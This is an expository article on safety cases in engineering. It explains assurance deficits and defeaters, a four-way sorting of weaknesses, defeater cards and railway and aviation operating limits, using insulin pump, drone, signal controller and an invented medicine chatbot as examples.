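# Classifying limitations, evidence gaps and uncertainty in safety cases

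## Safety cases and the weaknesses they carry

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, cars, medical devices, oil platforms and weapons. Definitions differ little. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, quotes one that also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

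Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the use of safety cases to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Before safety cases spread, regulators mostly required compliance with prescriptive codes. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a marked change in Europe, where developers and operators must now make their own argument that their systems are acceptably safe. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, notes that codes are based on what went wrong in the past and help less as systems grow more complex and less like their predecessors. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, including safety.) Codes also tend to leave their reasoning unstated.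 Rushby's example is the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for its methods. A safety case includes the reasoning, so reviewers can find fault with it.

### Who writes a safety case and who relies on it

In the British nuclear industry, the organisation responsible for a site, known as the dutyholder, writes and owns the safety case. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), consolidated its guidance in June 2026. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as returning to documents that dutyholders use to run their sites safely, rather than documents written mainly to satisfy the regulator. According to the new guide, ONR's *Safety cases*, a dutyholder may buy in the analysis, but it must be able to understand the work and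 remains legally responsible. It should also disclose where it used artificial intelligence to draft or analyse any part of the case.

A nuclear site licence requires the holder to have an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The regulator, ONR, assesses these cases and can set hold points between project stages. Before construction begins, for instance, there must be confidence that the civil structure will perform its safety function and that the layout does not rule out safe operation.

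In military procurement, under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), contractors can be required to produce safety cases, but only an accountable person may judge whether the risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The people accountable for operating the equipment then assess the risk again in their own setting, and may write a separate operating case where the two assessments differ.

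Independent reviewers should see the safety case before the decision, whoever makes it. Hawkins defines these reviewers as people who took no part in writing the case, whether colleagues, auditors, regulators or customers. They may know of contrary evidence from elsewhere, and they are better placed than the case's writers to notice an unstated assumption.

### The parts of the argument

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, sets out part of a safety argument for a hypothetical infusion pump that gives insulin to diabetic patients, and Hawkins used a similar example in 2025. The argument can be reduced to the following five statements.

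1. Claim: the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
2. Context: "the pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers, and "routine use" means use according to the user's guide for the conditions in the treatment guidelines.
3. Reasoning step: the pump is adequately safe if its makers have reduced the risk from each hazard in the hazard log as far as is reasonably practicable.
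4. Assumption: the hazard log contains every credible hazard.
5. Evidence: test results show that the pump does not deliver too much insulin during background delivery, mealtime doses or priming.

A claim is a statement that must be true for the argument to hold. The approval rests on the top claim, here the first statement. The reasoning step explains why the statements beneath a claim are enough to support it. Context defines the terms, and an assumption is something the argument takes as true without showing it. Evidence is the factual material at the bottom, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The test result in the list is invented for illustration and would support only the branch about dangerously low blood sugar. High blood sugar and infection, the other two hazards in Hawkins's initial log, need their own branches.

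The reasoning in a safety case is mostly inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but don't prove it. The argument also depends on statements that look like administrative details, such as the list of hazards in the hazard log. If the log lists three hazards and omits a fourth, a reviewer can't learn anything about the fourth from excellent evidence about the other three. Such omissions are easy to make because full safety cases are long. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary safety case for airport surface surveillance that already ran to 200 pages.

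### The baseline

The context statement limits approval to one system, one use and one body of evidence at one date. The baseline is the system, its use, its environment and the evidence as they stood when the safety case was approved. For the pump, it consists of the shipped design, the user's guide, the treatment guidelines, the intended patients and settings, and the hazard log and test results at that date. A later model with different software is outside the baseline, as is the same model on a ward where staff use it differently.

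Engineers therefore need a record of exactly what the approval covered. The Ministry of Defence places its requirements on "build state definition" next to those on change control. ONR expects the scope of a safety case to state any limits on its validity, including time periods. It also expects a full review at least every ten years, unless the dutyholder can justify a longer interval. The symptoms it lists of a poor case include failing to consider the cumulative effect of many modifications and still describing an ageing plant as it was when built.

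Evidence can also come from the wrong baseline. Hawkins and colleagues note that testers sometimes test a different version of the system by mistake, so a good result supports a claim about that version instead of the intended one. A safety case that was sound when approved can also stop holding even if its text hasn't changed. Hawkins attributes this to changes to the system or its operation, new evidence against a claim, and problems found through routine safety management.

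### Assurance deficits and defeaters

Hawkins asks people writing a safety case to look for weaknesses in it as they write. He raises several doubts about the pump's safety case. The design document may not match what the factory makes. Somebody may modify a pump after it leaves the factory, or a hospital may use it in an unplanned way. The hazard log may also be incomplete, because experience with earlier infusion pumps shows that the materials can cause allergic reactions, and the log does not list this hazard.

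Safety engineers use "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge that reduces confidence in a safety argument, and "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning may fail. While nobody knows whether the hazard log is complete, the pump's safety argument has an assurance deficit. The report of allergic reactions is a defeater because it describes a hazard missing from the log.

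Hawkins and colleagues compare assurance deficits to blind spots. Suppose a claim depends on a program always returning a value, and nobody has checked the code for infinite loops. The check might support the claim or refute it. Until someone runs it, the deficit shows reviewers where they might find evidence against the claim.

Defeaters can be rebutting or undercutting. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite conclusion, as the allergy report does by indicating that the log is incomplete. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. If inexperienced staff had compiled the log, it might still be complete, but the way they compiled it would no longer be a reason to think so. A defeater can fail. In Hawkins's example, pre-release tests show that the pumps are tamper-proof, which resolves the concern about later modification.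 He advises keeping a record of the exchange so that readers can see that the authors considered the problem.

No safety case is free of assurance deficits. Ruling out all harm would require considering every circumstance the system could meet and everything that could go wrong with it. Rushby observes that these possibilities are potentially infinite while the resources for exploring them are finite, so assurance cannot be an absolute guarantee. More evidence helps up to a point, but it also introduces new doubts. New tests may cover too few conditions, use a faulty standard to judge results or suffer from corrupted data. Hawkins and colleagues accept that removing every deficit is not normally possible, since in many cases one could keep producing evidence forever.

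People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The case had missed the key dangers, and operators at the aircraft's base did not know that the original safety case existed. ONR reproduces his criticisms for its inspectors and treats a "good news culture" in a safety case as a symptom of trouble. A reviewer should worry more about a safety case that lists no weaknesses than about one that lists them frankly.

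### Four working categories

A weakness, in the broad sense, is any reason to doubt a claim in the safety case. It is useful to divide weaknesses into four kinds.

- A declared limitation is a stated boundary outside which the safety case claims nothing. The pump's case covers the conditions in the treatment guidelines and makes no claim about treating any other.
- An evidence gap is support that a claim needs and does not have, though someone could in principle obtain it. The pump's software may contain an infinite loop, and nobody has run the analysis that would find one.
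- An unresolved uncertainty is doubt about a claim that remains after the planned evidence has come in. Experienced staff have finished the hazard study and others have reviewed it, yet there may be a hazard that none of them thought of.
- Drift is a difference that has opened between the baseline and how things are now. A hospital begins to run its pumps for longer hours than the safety case anticipated.

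This working division draws on several literatures and is not the official scheme of any standard. Its elements are familiar. In different places, ONR asks for limits on validity, a plan to deal with outstanding safety issues, a clear account of uncertainty and an accurate picture of the plant in its current state, but it does not turn these into four classes of weakness. Researchers have not settled the vocabulary either. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the literature uses "doubt", "defeater" and "uncertainty" without consistent categories, and they called for a taxonomy.

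In the older terms, evidence gaps and unresolved uncertainties are both assurance deficits. A declared limitation need not be one, because the argument's claims do not extend beyond the declared boundary. Drift can create a deficit by turning good evidence about the approved system into weak evidence about the present one. A weakness can also change from one kind to another. Doubt about the hazard log is an evidence gap before the planned study and an unresolved uncertainty after it, so reviewers need tests as well as definitions to classify weaknesses.

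A project could avoid that work by putting all its weaknesses into one list. Haddon-Cave found a similar fault in poor safety cases, which gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. "Not for use outside the treatment guidelines" and "overdose alarm not tested" would each take up one line, and a reviewer could not tell from the list which should hold up approval.

Sorting weaknesses deals with this but allows a different abuse. An author who is short of evidence can describe the untested alarm as a limitation. The request for a test then goes away, while patients face the same danger as before. Calling it an uncertainty can have much the same effect if the test was really skipped because of its cost. ONR has seen dutyholders do something similar when they postponed a readily fixable shortfall by moving it to a forward action plan with uncertain dates. The sorting method needs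 to make dangerous weaknesses stand out without giving authors a harmless-sounding name to hide them under.

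## Finding a weakness and deciding what kind it is

Reviewers have to find a weakness before they can classify it. Reading a safety case from start to finish is a poor way to find weaknesses, because the text covers only what its writers thought of. Hawkins and colleagues propose looking for each point where the writers ask readers to take something on trust.

### Searching point by point

Writers of safety cases make three kinds of assertion. When they support a claim with other claims, they assert that the supporting claims, if true, are enough to support it. Hawkins and colleagues call this an asserted inference. When writers bring in a definition, an assumption or a document such as a hazard log, they assert that it suits this system and this use. This is an asserted context. When they cite test results, they assert that the results are good enough for the claim above them. This is an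 asserted solution, since "solution" is the usual word for evidence in diagrams of safety arguments.

Each of these places is an "assurance claim point", and at each one the reviewer asks what reduces confidence. At an inference, the reviewer checks whether all the supporting claims could be true and the claim above them still false. Context and evidence must each be appropriate and trustworthy. Suppose the writers cite stress tests to show that a component can tolerate its operating forces. That type of test may be inappropriate for the claim, or the results may be untrustworthy because the testers didn't follow the procedure. Hawkins and colleagues consider trustworthiness generally easier to argue than appropriateness, so reviewers should be wary when the writers defend the test procedure at length but the choice of test only briefly.

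The first two levels of the insulin pump argument contain ten claim points. Five are at the top level. One of these is the inference, which needs little defence because arguing hazard by hazard is standard practice. The other four concern the design document, the hazard list, the details of patients and settings, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". One level down, the argument divides doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Although this division looks exhaustive, the definition may not make clear whether a dose triggered by an attacker over Bluetooth, which some pumps use, counts as commanded. A reviewer who checked only the test results would miss this ambiguity.

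After finding a deficit, the reviewer asks how likely it is that evidence against the claim exists, and how much of the rest of the argument depends on the claim. Hawkins and colleagues ask both questions about the possibility that a word processor corrupted the pump's design document. They take the absence of reports of such a defect in the program as a sign that corruption is unlikely. Little depends on the word processor, because engineers will also test the pump as built, and those tests would expose an error in the document.

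A large argument may have too many claim points to write a justification for each. Hawkins and colleagues would prioritise the points behind the most significant reductions in risk, and they warn that leaving any out needs care. Reviewers should also compare points with one another, because two lines of argument that appear independent may share a deficit, and discovering it can undermine both.

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets rules for drawing safety arguments as diagrams and includes these claim points. It also offers reviewers a list of things to check in the support for a claim, which they can use as prompts:

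- Coverage: do the writers draw a conclusion about all hazards from evidence about some of them?
- Dependency: do two kinds of evidence start from the same flawed model of the system?
- Definition: is the claim so narrow ("The system is safe on Tuesdays") that it cannot support an approval?
- Directness: do the writers cite the way the team worked in support of a claim about what the system does?
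- Relevance: do tests of an earlier software version stand in for tests of the present one?
- Robustness: does the system only just meet the requirement, so that a small change in the evidence would overturn the claim?

### Why confidence needs its own argument

Hawkins and colleagues say that the answers to these questions don't belong in the safety argument itself. They found that writers usually put both the reasons why the system is safe and the reasons for believing those reasons in one argument. Writers included anything that might bear on safety, some of it "just in case". The resulting arguments were long and rambling, lacked necessary parts, and made weaknesses easy to overlook.

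They therefore split the document into a safety argument and a confidence argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system, its parts and their properties, and each claim must have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to accept the safety argument's assertions. It covers matters such as test plans, development tools and version control, and each piece of it is attached to one claim point. For each point, it must give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining deficits and show that they are too small to cause concern.

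For the pump, "the pump does not deliver too much insulin during a mealtime dose" is part of the safety argument, and "the testers used the right version of the pump" is part of the confidence argument. The patient may receive an overdose if the first statement is false, whereas if the second is false, nobody yet knows whether the patient is in danger. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) draw a similar line in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, which sets out their strict method for building safety cases. They regard a doubt that can only be settled by changing the system as more a hazard than a defeater. Reviewers need this distinction when they sort weaknesses, because a hazard mistaken for a doubt about paperwork will get only as much attention as a paperwork problem.

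Hawkins and colleagues report that, in their preliminary experience, separation produced clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument. This is encouraging, but they devised the method themselves.

### Sorting by place, attack, source and error

Researchers have proposed several ways to sort what such a search finds. An invented example makes them easier to compare. A company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and its safety case claims that the chatbot will not recommend a dangerous dose to any user. The company has tested the chatbot only in English.

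The three kinds of assertion already classify weaknesses by where they occur in the argument. The chatbot's weakness is at an asserted solution, because the test results, even if trustworthy, are not appropriate evidence for a claim about every user.

Weaknesses can also be sorted by which part of the argument they challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby credit the philosopher John Pollock with the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters, to which Weinstock and colleagues later added undermining ones. In this three-way division, undermining defeaters challenge the evidence, and undercutting defeaters challenge the reasoning from evidence to claim. SCSC illustrates undercutting with an observer who concludes from a vehicle's speed of 80 mph that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the vehicle is on a private road, the speed is right but the conclusion no longer follows. A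 faulty speedometer would instead undermine the evidence. If inexperienced staff compiled the pump's hazard log, that would also count as undermining, because it casts doubt on the log itself.

The English-only tests undercut the chatbot's claim. Reviewers can't always be so definite at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a doubt about whether a formal verification (a mathematical proof about software) handles concurrent processes correctly. Until somebody investigates, the fault could be in the claim, the evidence, the reasoning or the system. They record a general doubt against the relevant claim and make it more specific later. Choosing the target carefully matters because, according to SCSC, reviewers often challenge evidence that is valid in itself when the problem is how the writers used it. The effect on the rest of the argument is then unclear. The vocabulary is unsettled even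 within the SCSC standard, where two sections use "rebuttal" and "undercutting" differently, which a footnote says will be corrected in the next version.

Bloomfield and Rushby have another scheme for doubts that remain in a finished case, and they sort these by source. It comes out of a short calculation. Let C be the claim. An argument is deductive if the truth of its supporting claims guarantees the truth of C. If the argument is not deductive, assume the worst, which is that C is false. If it is deductive, and reviewers have already rejected anything logically invalid, then C can be false only if the evidence fails to establish what the writers cite it for or a step of reasoning inside the argument is wrong. Adding up these possibilities gives an upper limit:

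P(C is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

A deductiveness doubt concerns something the argument leaves out. Engineers may design a system to withstand two simultaneous faults and have good evidence that two is enough, yet three could occur. The chatbot's untested languages would be another example, since the argument omits them. An evidential doubt, in Bloomfield and Rushby's narrow sense, is a small systematic worry about a type of evidence. For example, people who review alarms from automatic code checkers sometimes dismiss a real one. An interior doubt concerns a step of reasoning that is unconvincingly justified or may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby use the formula to classify doubts and need only rough estimates of the probabilities.

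Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the same method to the most advanced general-purpose AI models and suggested a fourth source, "contextual doubt", which arises from outside factors that affect safety but that the developer can't control. They call their analysis preliminary, and the new category overlaps with deductiveness, where Bloomfield and Rushby had already placed a third fault arriving from the environment. The addition is still a useful reminder to look beyond the argument itself. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because a doubt about the environment could call for a boundary, more evidence or a check on what has changed.

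The most detailed scheme sorts weaknesses by type of error. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024 that contained safety arguments. Many papers presented part of a safety case and mentioned no defeaters. The team ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including its own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently gave each defeater a descriptive label, then compared labels and merged those that overlapped. The team adopted an existing list of fallacies for errors of logic and arrived at seven types, which it illustrates with drones.

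| Type of defeater | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The writers infer from two one-minute flights that the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Contextual | The pilot miscalculates the time of the mission |
| Evidence validity | Tests of the maximum safe wind speed did not include turbulent winds |
| Requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural | An electrical short damages the transmitter, and there is no backup |
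| Adversarial | Somebody deliberately jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle |

This makes a good checklist, and it can even turn up faults in published examples. The list of fallacies includes arguing from ignorance, or treating a lack of evidence against something as evidence for it. The pump argument comes close to this when it relies on the absence of reports about the word processor, but it avoids the fallacy because it also relies on tests of the finished pump.

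The taxonomy is less reliable for sorting weaknesses, because its types are based on different things. "Adversarial" describes who caused the problem, "structural" describes where it is, and "uncertainty" describes the state of knowledge. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap. For example, the chatbot's tests could go under evidence validity or under hasty generalisation, one of the fallacies. Problems caused by change over time are also spread across types. Drifting data comes under evidence validity, outdated requirements come under requirements, and a shift in operating conditions counts as contextual. The sample is small, and the researchers left validation with users to future work.

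### A test by remedy

A reviewer could fill in all of these schemes for the chatbot and still not know whether the company may let people use it. The four working categories (declared limitation, evidence gap, unresolved uncertainty and drift) are meant to help with that decision, so reviewers should choose between them based on what somebody has to do about the weakness.

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* lists four responses to a deficit: change the design or the requirements, restrict operation, gather more information, or accept the risk. Hawkins and colleagues also list four, but they leave out acceptance and split the gathering of evidence into an independent source for the safety argument and further support for the confidence argument. They treat tolerating a deficit as a judgement about whatever remains after the other actions. Their order is safer, because a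 writer in a hurry could read the York list as a set of equal options and choose acceptance as the easiest.

Three of York's responses each fit one category fairly well. Restricting operation fits a declared limitation, because stating a boundary without restricting operation to it only describes how far the evidence extends. Gathering information fits an evidence gap, and accepting the risk fits an unresolved uncertainty once somebody has assessed what could go wrong.

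Changing the design has no category of its own, but it is often the best response to a gap that nobody can practicably close. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of adding a hardware backup when engineers cannot show with enough confidence that software has a property that safety depends on. The claim then depends less on the missing evidence. A design change can also limit the harm from an unresolved uncertainty. Because any design change produces a different system, reviewers have to search the affected part of the argument for weaknesses again.

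The University of York wrote the four responses for gaps in knowledge, not for drift. With drift, the team may know the approved system thoroughly and have excellent evidence about it, but people are now using a different system. Somebody has to compare the present system with the baseline, then either restore what the approval covered or revise the safety case. The four responses apply only after that.

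Drift can begin with good practice. Under York's advice on restrictions, operators may start with tight restrictions and loosen them as experience shows that the risk is lower than feared. This lets a project learn without exposing people to intolerable risk. But each loosening changes the approved use, which causes drift if nobody updates the safety case.

Reviewers can apply the test as a series of questions.

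1. Do the system, its use, its environment and the evidence still match the baseline? If they do not, the difference is drift.
2. Does the claim extend to the situation in doubt? If it does not, and a working restriction keeps the system out of that situation, the weakness is a declared limitation.
3. Has the team gathered the evidence that the claim needs? If it has not, and somebody could obtain that evidence, there is an evidence gap.
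4. Does doubt remain with that evidence in hand? If so, it is an unresolved uncertainty.

The third question refers to what the claim needs, which may be more than the team planned. Otherwise a writer could plan a single test, run it and call everything else uncertain. A writer who calls a weakness a "limitation" should also be able to show that the restriction works, and one who calls it an "uncertainty" should be able to produce the results that failed to settle the question.

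### The English-only chatbot in all four categories

Suppose first that the company accepts questions only in English. A filter rejects other languages, and the safety case makes no claims about them. The lack of tests in those languages is then a declared limitation. Stating the restriction only in the user guide would not be enough, because a person who typed a question in Portuguese would still get an answer. The safety argument now depends partly on the filter, so the filter also needs to be checked for weaknesses. For example, it might misidentify the language of a short message or fail to handle one that mixes two languages.

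If the company accepts every language but has tested only English, it has an evidence gap, because its claim covers any user. It could find testers who speak Portuguese and pharmacists to check the answers, so the appropriate response is to run the tests. The company could block other languages until it has the results.

Now suppose the company does test in Portuguese. In one set of tests, the chatbot appears as safe as it is in English. In another, with different questions, its warnings about doses are less clear. The company checks the translations, looks for scoring errors and commissions another round of tests, but the results are still inconclusive, so it has an unresolved uncertainty. If it had stopped after the first two sets disagreed, when there was still an obvious test to run, it would have had an evidence gap.

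In the fourth version, the company won approval for an English-only service. Six months later, a product team switched on Portuguese because customers had asked for it. A reviewer who looked only at the safety case would miss this drift, but someone comparing the languages listed in the baseline with those in the product would see it.

The fourth version also contains a gap, since nobody has tested the Portuguese service. Reviewers should record both weaknesses and deal with the drift first, because the company needs Portuguese tests for a revised safety case only if it keeps the service rather than switching it off again.

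"We tested only in English" is true in the first, second and fourth versions, but the category of the weakness depends on who can use the chatbot, what evidence the claim needs and what the company changed after approval. A safety case that reports only the language of its tests leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know.

### Faults that need repair

Some findings should not go into any of the four categories. If the reasoning is invalid, a key term is undefined, or good evidence contradicts a claim, the argument is broken and somebody has to repair it. Restricting use or gathering more of the same evidence does not make a circular argument sound, and nobody can sensibly accept the risk of one.

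Barrett and colleagues include such errors in a checklist for AI safety cases. In their example of circular reasoning, a company claims that its AI system lacks a dangerous ability and cites an evaluation whose designers had assumed that AI systems lack it. They also warn about words that shift in meaning. "Uplift", the extra help a system gives an attacker, might have a strict meaning in a high-level claim and a looser one in the claims beneath it. Each claim could then look well supported even though the lower claims don't establish the high-level one.

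Reviewers should deal with missing definitions early. In the review process that SCSC describes, they check that the argument is understandable before criticising its strength, and they may have to demand more context before continuing. Gohar and colleagues illustrate one fallacy with an instruction to use a drone battery "fresh off the charger", which leaves open how long it has been charging. No test can support a claim about such a battery until someone defines the phrase.

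A doubtful reasoning step may also need repair. If the step seems right and only its justification is weak, Bloomfield and Rushby do not object to recording a residual doubt. But if the supporting claims may not lead to the conclusion, they want the doubt investigated and eliminated, because correcting one step can force changes to others nearby.

Contrary evidence is the most urgent of these faults. SCSC gives the example of a claim that a certain failure has never occurred, which an earlier incident report could rebut. Barrett and colleagues treat a claim as unsupported if reviewers uphold a doubt that is still exploratory, and as false if they uphold an exact defeater. When a claim loses its support, every higher claim that depends on it does too, including the top one. If one of the Portuguese tests shows the chatbot recommending a lethal dose, the claim about "any user" is false, and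 the company can no longer call the chatbot's safety in Portuguese uncertain. It has to correct the chatbot, or narrow the claim and enforce the new limit.

Unstated assumptions are easier to repair. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for things that people take for granted without noticing. The writers can add the assumption to the argument, with evidence if needed, and reviewers can then apply the test by remedy. For example, "All users write in English" might be a boundary that the company enforces or an assumption with no evidence behind it.

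### The record to keep

People who weren't at the review will later need to understand what the reviewers decided. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each defeater. They drew 16 criteria for good documentation from a review of 46 papers, mostly on safety cases, with some on AI auditing and software design. The criteria include recording how someone found the defeater, the reasons for dismissing it and the events that should reopen it.

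The card starts with an identifier, a tag, a type, a version, a date and a status. The other fields answer six questions.

- What: the affected claim or evidence, a description of the defeater and its source.
- Why: the rationale, the underlying assumptions and the severity. Projects can borrow an established scale here, as aviation does with its severity classes.
- Who: the people who assessed it, by expertise, and any automated tools.
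- When: the trigger, the frequency and the stage of the system's life.
- Where: the component and the operating conditions.
- How: the monitoring and mitigation, how reliable these are, their limitations and the risks that remain.

There is also room for comments, including disagreements.

Filling in so many fields forces people to be specific. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". Their example card is much more specific. It covers a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The drone's safety argument treats the combination as a safeguard against the failure of any one sensor. But according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, and the problem occurred in 15% of 100 test missions. The entries can also expose a weak remedy. Here, the remedy is to keep the camera from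 pointing too close to the sun, which helps with glare but not with the cloud, radar clutter and calibration problems also mentioned on the card. The card does at least list degradation of several sensors among the remaining risks and gives the status as open.

Gohar and colleagues tested the form on two case studies, this drone and a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards from seven systems. They have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether cards lead to better reviews or how much work they add. They suggest trying the cards first where one team develops a system and another maintains it.

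The card needs three more fields for sorting: category, baseline and disposition. The baseline gives the version of the system, which a reviewer needs when looking for drift, because the existing "version" field gives the version of the defeater. The disposition records the decision on whether to fix the weakness, restrict use, gather evidence, accept the weakness or withdraw approval. A card for the chatbot, in the scenario where the company had planned to accept every language, might read as follows.

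| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | LANG-01, open |
| Affected claim | The chatbot will not recommend a dangerous dose to any user |
| Description and source | All tests were in English; an outside reviewer noticed this in the test report |
| Underlying assumption | Safe behaviour in English carries over to other languages |
| Severity | High, because a wrong dose could kill |
| Reviewers | A pharmacist and a test engineer, neither of whom speaks Portuguese |
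| Trigger and stage | Any question in another language, from the first day of use |
| Component and conditions | Answers on the public website |
| Mitigation and its limits | A filter blocks other languages but can miss messages that mix two |
| Remaining risk | Some mixed messages will still get an answer |
| Category (added) | Evidence gap |
| Baseline (added) | Model 2.1, with the English tests of February |
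| Disposition (added) | Restrict use to English; gather evidence before opening other languages |

The entry on reviewers shows that the people who assessed the gap could not have judged an answer in Portuguese. Once the filter is working and the safety case limits its claim to English, the category changes to "declared limitation". The card should show when the category changed and who agreed to it.

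Teams should also keep the cards for doubts they dismiss. A set of cards that looks complete can still mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out defeaters, misclassify them or record only the minor ones to make a safety case look robust. A reviewer should therefore pick some claim points, search them again for weaknesses, and check whether the serious ones have cards.

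## When a declared limitation is acceptable

A declared limitation narrows the top claim of a safety case. In a hypothetical example, a supplier has tested its electronic controller for railway signals down to −10 °C and wants to sell it for a line where winter nights reach −25 °C. The supplier's safety case claims that the controller is safe on that line. When a reviewer notices that there are no tests in severe cold, the supplier adds "Not for use below −10 °C" to the manual. This is only a disclaimer, because the safety case still covers the line all year round and the controller will still run at temperatures below those tested.

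To declare a limitation, the supplier has to rewrite the claim as "the controller is safe on this line while the temperature in its cabinet stays above −10 °C". The supplier then no longer needs tests at −25 °C, but must show that the cabinet stays warm enough or that the controller shuts down safely before it gets too cold. This can be worthwhile because a heater and a thermometer are easier to test than a complex controller.

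### Five checks

Reviewers should take the checks in order, since there is little point in asking who enforces a boundary that nobody can observe.

1. The claim matches the limit. The supplier has rewritten the top claim, and the contract and the approval use the same wording.
2. Somebody or something can observe the boundary in operation. A thermometer can show that the cabinet is at −8 °C. Nobody can say exactly when "exceptionally cold weather" begins.
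3. Something enforces the boundary. A heater keeps the cabinet warm, and a cut-out turns the signals red if the temperature falls to −5 °C. Setting the cut-out at −10 °C would leave no margin for an inaccurate thermometer, and the controller might have to shut itself down in conditions where nobody has tested it.
4. A named party has accepted the duty. The railway's maintenance department has agreed to service the heaters and has the staff to do it. Putting the department's name in a manual does not show that it agreed, or even that it knows.
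5. Somebody detects a breach, and the breach has a consequence. The cabinet records its temperature, an alarm sounds in the control room, and engineers inspect the controller before it goes back into service.

If the claim has not changed, the reviewer can treat the missing evidence as a gap without checking further. A vague boundary is often easy to fix by making it measurable, as the supplier does by replacing "cold weather" with a cabinet temperature. Missing enforcement is harder to fix. A written procedure may be enough if a breach would do little harm and staff would notice it quickly. If a breach could kill someone before anyone notices, the reviewer should expect equipment that prevents it and evidence that the equipment works.

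### Application conditions in railway signalling

NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch edition of the European railway signalling standard EN 50129, uses the term "safety-related application conditions" for the rules that others must follow for the equipment to be safe. A safety case must conclude by arguing that the system is adequately safe "subject to compliance with the specified application conditions". The conditions are therefore part of the top claim, so anyone who accepts the claim also accepts the conditions.

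Every application condition needs a link to at least one hazard. If the writers cannot find a hazard that breaking a rule would cause, either the rule is not an application condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. Each condition also needs an identified receiver, such as the operator or the maintainer. The receiver must be able to understand the condition without looking at other documents, and an auditor must be able to check it. If the writers publish the condition in several languages, the versions must agree.

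NEN includes a template with seven fields. For the signal controller, a completed one might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | COLD-01 |
| Title | Minimum cabinet temperature |
| Origin | Climate test report |
| Hazard | The controller fails in the cold and shows green when the track ahead is occupied |
| Receiver | Railway maintenance department |
| Text | Keep the cabinet above −5 °C whenever the controller is switched on |
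| Verification | Test the heater every autumn; review the temperature record every month |

The template has no fields for the receiver's agreement or for what happens if the receiver breaks the condition. Projects that adopt it should add both.

The duty to meet a condition can pass from one organisation to the next. A supplier that sells a controller to many railways cannot know where each one will install it, so its safety case contains conditions. The engineers who design the signalling for a particular station then write their own safety case. For each condition they inherit, they must either provide evidence that they have met it or pass it on, in whole or in part. Conditions that operation depends on eventually pass to the operator or the maintainer. The body accountable for running the railway decides whether to accept the system, so it can refuse conditions it cannot meet.

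Passing on many conditions creates a lot of work for whoever must apply them. More generic products usually need more conditions, because their makers know less about how customers will use them. NEN names several kinds of bad condition: those that are impossible or unreasonable to apply, those that are unclear to the user, those that a better design would have made unnecessary, and those that people wrongly believe they have applied. The last kind is especially dangerous because the paperwork looks complete, so a reviewer who finds COLD-01 marked as closed should ask to see the heater.

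A railway signalling safety case is valid only within the specified range of climate, vibration, electrical interference and similar influences, but designers should still keep the equipment safe outside that range as far as is reasonably practicable. If a railway's climate is too severe for the equipment, the supplier can agree with the railway to control the climate around it, as with the heated cabinet.

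A new edition of the standard replaced the 2018 text in May 2026, published in Britain as BSI's *Railway Application* (2026). Countries have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw national standards that conflict with the new edition. Its list of significant changes includes cybersecurity, tools and qualification tests, but not application conditions.

### Aircraft limits and driving domains

In aviation, limits are part of the approval itself. When the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a type of aircraft, the certificate includes its operating limitations, such as maximum speeds and weights. The approved flight manual repeats them for the crew. Federal rules forbid anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with them, so the duty falls on the operator and the pilot as well as the manufacturer. (Some limits also come from software problems that are still open when the authority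 approves the aircraft.)

Cockpit instruments show many of these limits. On a large jet, the crew can read the airspeed and the maximum operating speed, and a warning sounds if the aircraft goes more than slightly over. Designers must also leave a margin between that maximum and the speed the structure can withstand, so a pilot who briefly exceeds this limitation in turbulence does not necessarily endanger the aircraft. Aviation can rely on people to keep to limits partly because they have training, instruments and licences they can lose.

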